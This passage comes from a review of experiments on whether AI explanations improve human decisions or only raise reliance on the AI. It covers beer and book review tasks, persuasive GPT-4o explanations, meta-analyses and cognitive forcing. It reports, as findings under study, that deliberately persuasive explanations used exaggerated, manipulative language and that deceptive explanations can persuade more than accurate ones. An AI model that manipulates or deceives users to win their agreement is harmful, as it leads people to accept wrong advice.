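The AI's help was useful even without explanations. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, while those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than the AI alone. When an explanation of the AI's answer was added, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

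Explanations tended to make people's decisions more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made decisions on the beer reviews and law questions less accurate, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. On book reviews, however, people did 5% better with an explanation than without one when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, and they may have become warier after seeing the AI make several plain mistakes.

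Participants' opinions of the AI did not match how much it helped them. On the law questions, 63% found it useful when it gave one type of explanation, compared with 45% when it gave only a confidence figure, but their answers were about equally accurate in both cases.

The explanation that people liked was also meant to discourage blind trust. It gave reasons only for the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high, and added reasons for the second most likely answer when confidence was low. As intended, people followed the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they did not get significantly more cases right. Doubting the AI was not enough, because they then had to solve the problem themselves. They also had to catch the cases where the AI was confident but wrong, and in those they saw reasons only for the wrong answer.

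### Reasons written by language models

A developer can instruct a language model to argue more or less forcefully for its answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested what this does to decisions. GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income, from a table of facts. It was right about two thirds of the time for the students and about three quarters for the incomes. The 320 participants were divided evenly among four conditions:

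- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a neutral explanation
- the prediction with a somewhat persuasive explanation
- the prediction with an extremely persuasive explanation

Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them.

The explanations did not change how accurate the decisions were, but they did change how often people followed the AI, though not as Marusich and colleagues had predicted. Reliance rose significantly with the neutral explanations, rose less clearly with the somewhat persuasive ones, and then tapered off. The most extreme explanations, which also slowed decisions, used exaggerated and manipulative language that may have put people off. Because even neutral explanations raised reliance, a developer can't count on a neutral tone to avoid undue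 influence.

People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. When people also saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and they were less able to tell the two apart. About 31% of participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one did better than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations. This difference in performance could be due to chance, and Marusich and colleagues did not plan the comparison of performance or of reliance in advance, so both need repeating. The model was old by the time the results appeared, but they compared its explanations with those of newer models and found them similar enough to expect much the same result.

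*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fits the same pattern. Its participants were right 37.0% of the time before they saw any advice and about half the time after they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

Several findings that Marusich and colleagues cite fill in the picture:

- Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate how accurate a language model is when it explains its answers.
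- Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones.
- Martens and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn tables of feature attributions into stories. About nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the tables, and people's grasp of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly. Their decisions agreed with the model's no more often than before.

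In the last study, understanding rose but acceptance did not. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues found higher acceptance without a gain in accuracy, so measuring one of these outcomes cannot substitute for measuring another.

### What the pooled results say

A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that AI assistance improved people's decisions, but adding explanations to the AI's answers had no reliable further effect. A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. According to a Big Medium blog post about that analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, it covered more than 300 measured effects, and neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI did together.

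An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. The individual experiments support the second view. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which showing people each feature's importance led them to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at overriding incorrect advice. Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) reported that, at a public art festival, explanations improved people's decisions about mushrooms. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a finding that causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong.

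### Why explanations help in some experiments and not in others

One reason for the conflicting results is the difference in skill between the AI and its users. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations slightly improved the participants' decisions by making people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

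Undiscriminating trust can still improve decisions when the AI is more accurate than the user. Suppose a buyer would be right 60% of the time alone, and an explanation persuades them to adopt the AI's answer in 20 more cases, whether or not it is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the buyer gets about 15 of those cases right instead of 12, but if it is right only half the time, the buyer gets about 10. The same explanation would look helpful in an experiment with the first AI and harmful in one with the second, although the buyer was no better at judging advice in either.

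The experiment also tested a cue that only appeared to indicate whether the AI's advice was right. The AI assessed each car separately from its photographs and its specifications, and some participants saw both assessments along with the combined advice. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, and they made no use of disagreement. A justification that lists several supporting reasons may also make people more likely to follow advice, even if all the reasons rest on one mistake.

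How easily users can check the advice probably matters more than how much the explanation tells them. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which the best predictor of reliance was whether a person could verify a claim independently. This would explain the exception in Bansal and colleagues' results, since anyone can reread a book review and see that the AI has misjudged it. Law questions are harder to check, because finding the flaw in a good-looking argument for the wrong option takes most of the work of answering the question. The income predictions are harder still, because nothing on the screen confirms what a stranger earned.

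The car program's justification is similar to the book review case if the driver then checks the flow of petrol. A driver who only reads the justification and finds it plausible is like someone reading an argument about a law question.

Inconsistencies in an explanation can also help people notice errors. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which such inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers in particular. *AI Knows Best?* similarly reports that people were more likely to question an AI when its written and visual explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong in the same way, they doubly misled people. Training a model to write smoother explanations may therefore remove some of the signs that help people notice its mistakes.

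Expertise has a less simple effect. *AI Knows Best?* cites evidence that people with little knowledge of a task are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. But in research on medical images that Mishra and colleagues describe, less experienced users also benefited most from more detailed AI output. Experience also gives little protection when users have nothing to check an answer against. Justifications still influenced Ye and Johnson's auditors, who were seasoned professionals.

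### Making people check

If supporting explanations mainly increase trust, a system could reserve them for users who trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes this. It hypothesizes that explanations given when trust is low will stop users from dismissing good advice, and will increase their acceptance of bad advice less than explanations shown every time, which would also reach users who already trust the system too much. The proposal agrees with Alam's finding that explanations mattered only at critical points. However, it requires the system to estimate the user's trust, and a user may have good reason for distrust.

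Another approach, known as cognitive forcing, requires users to make some effort before accepting the advice. For example, they might have to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Mishra and colleagues report that this reduces over-reliance but makes more work for the user. Bo and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found a similar trade-off when they tested several measures for language models. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.
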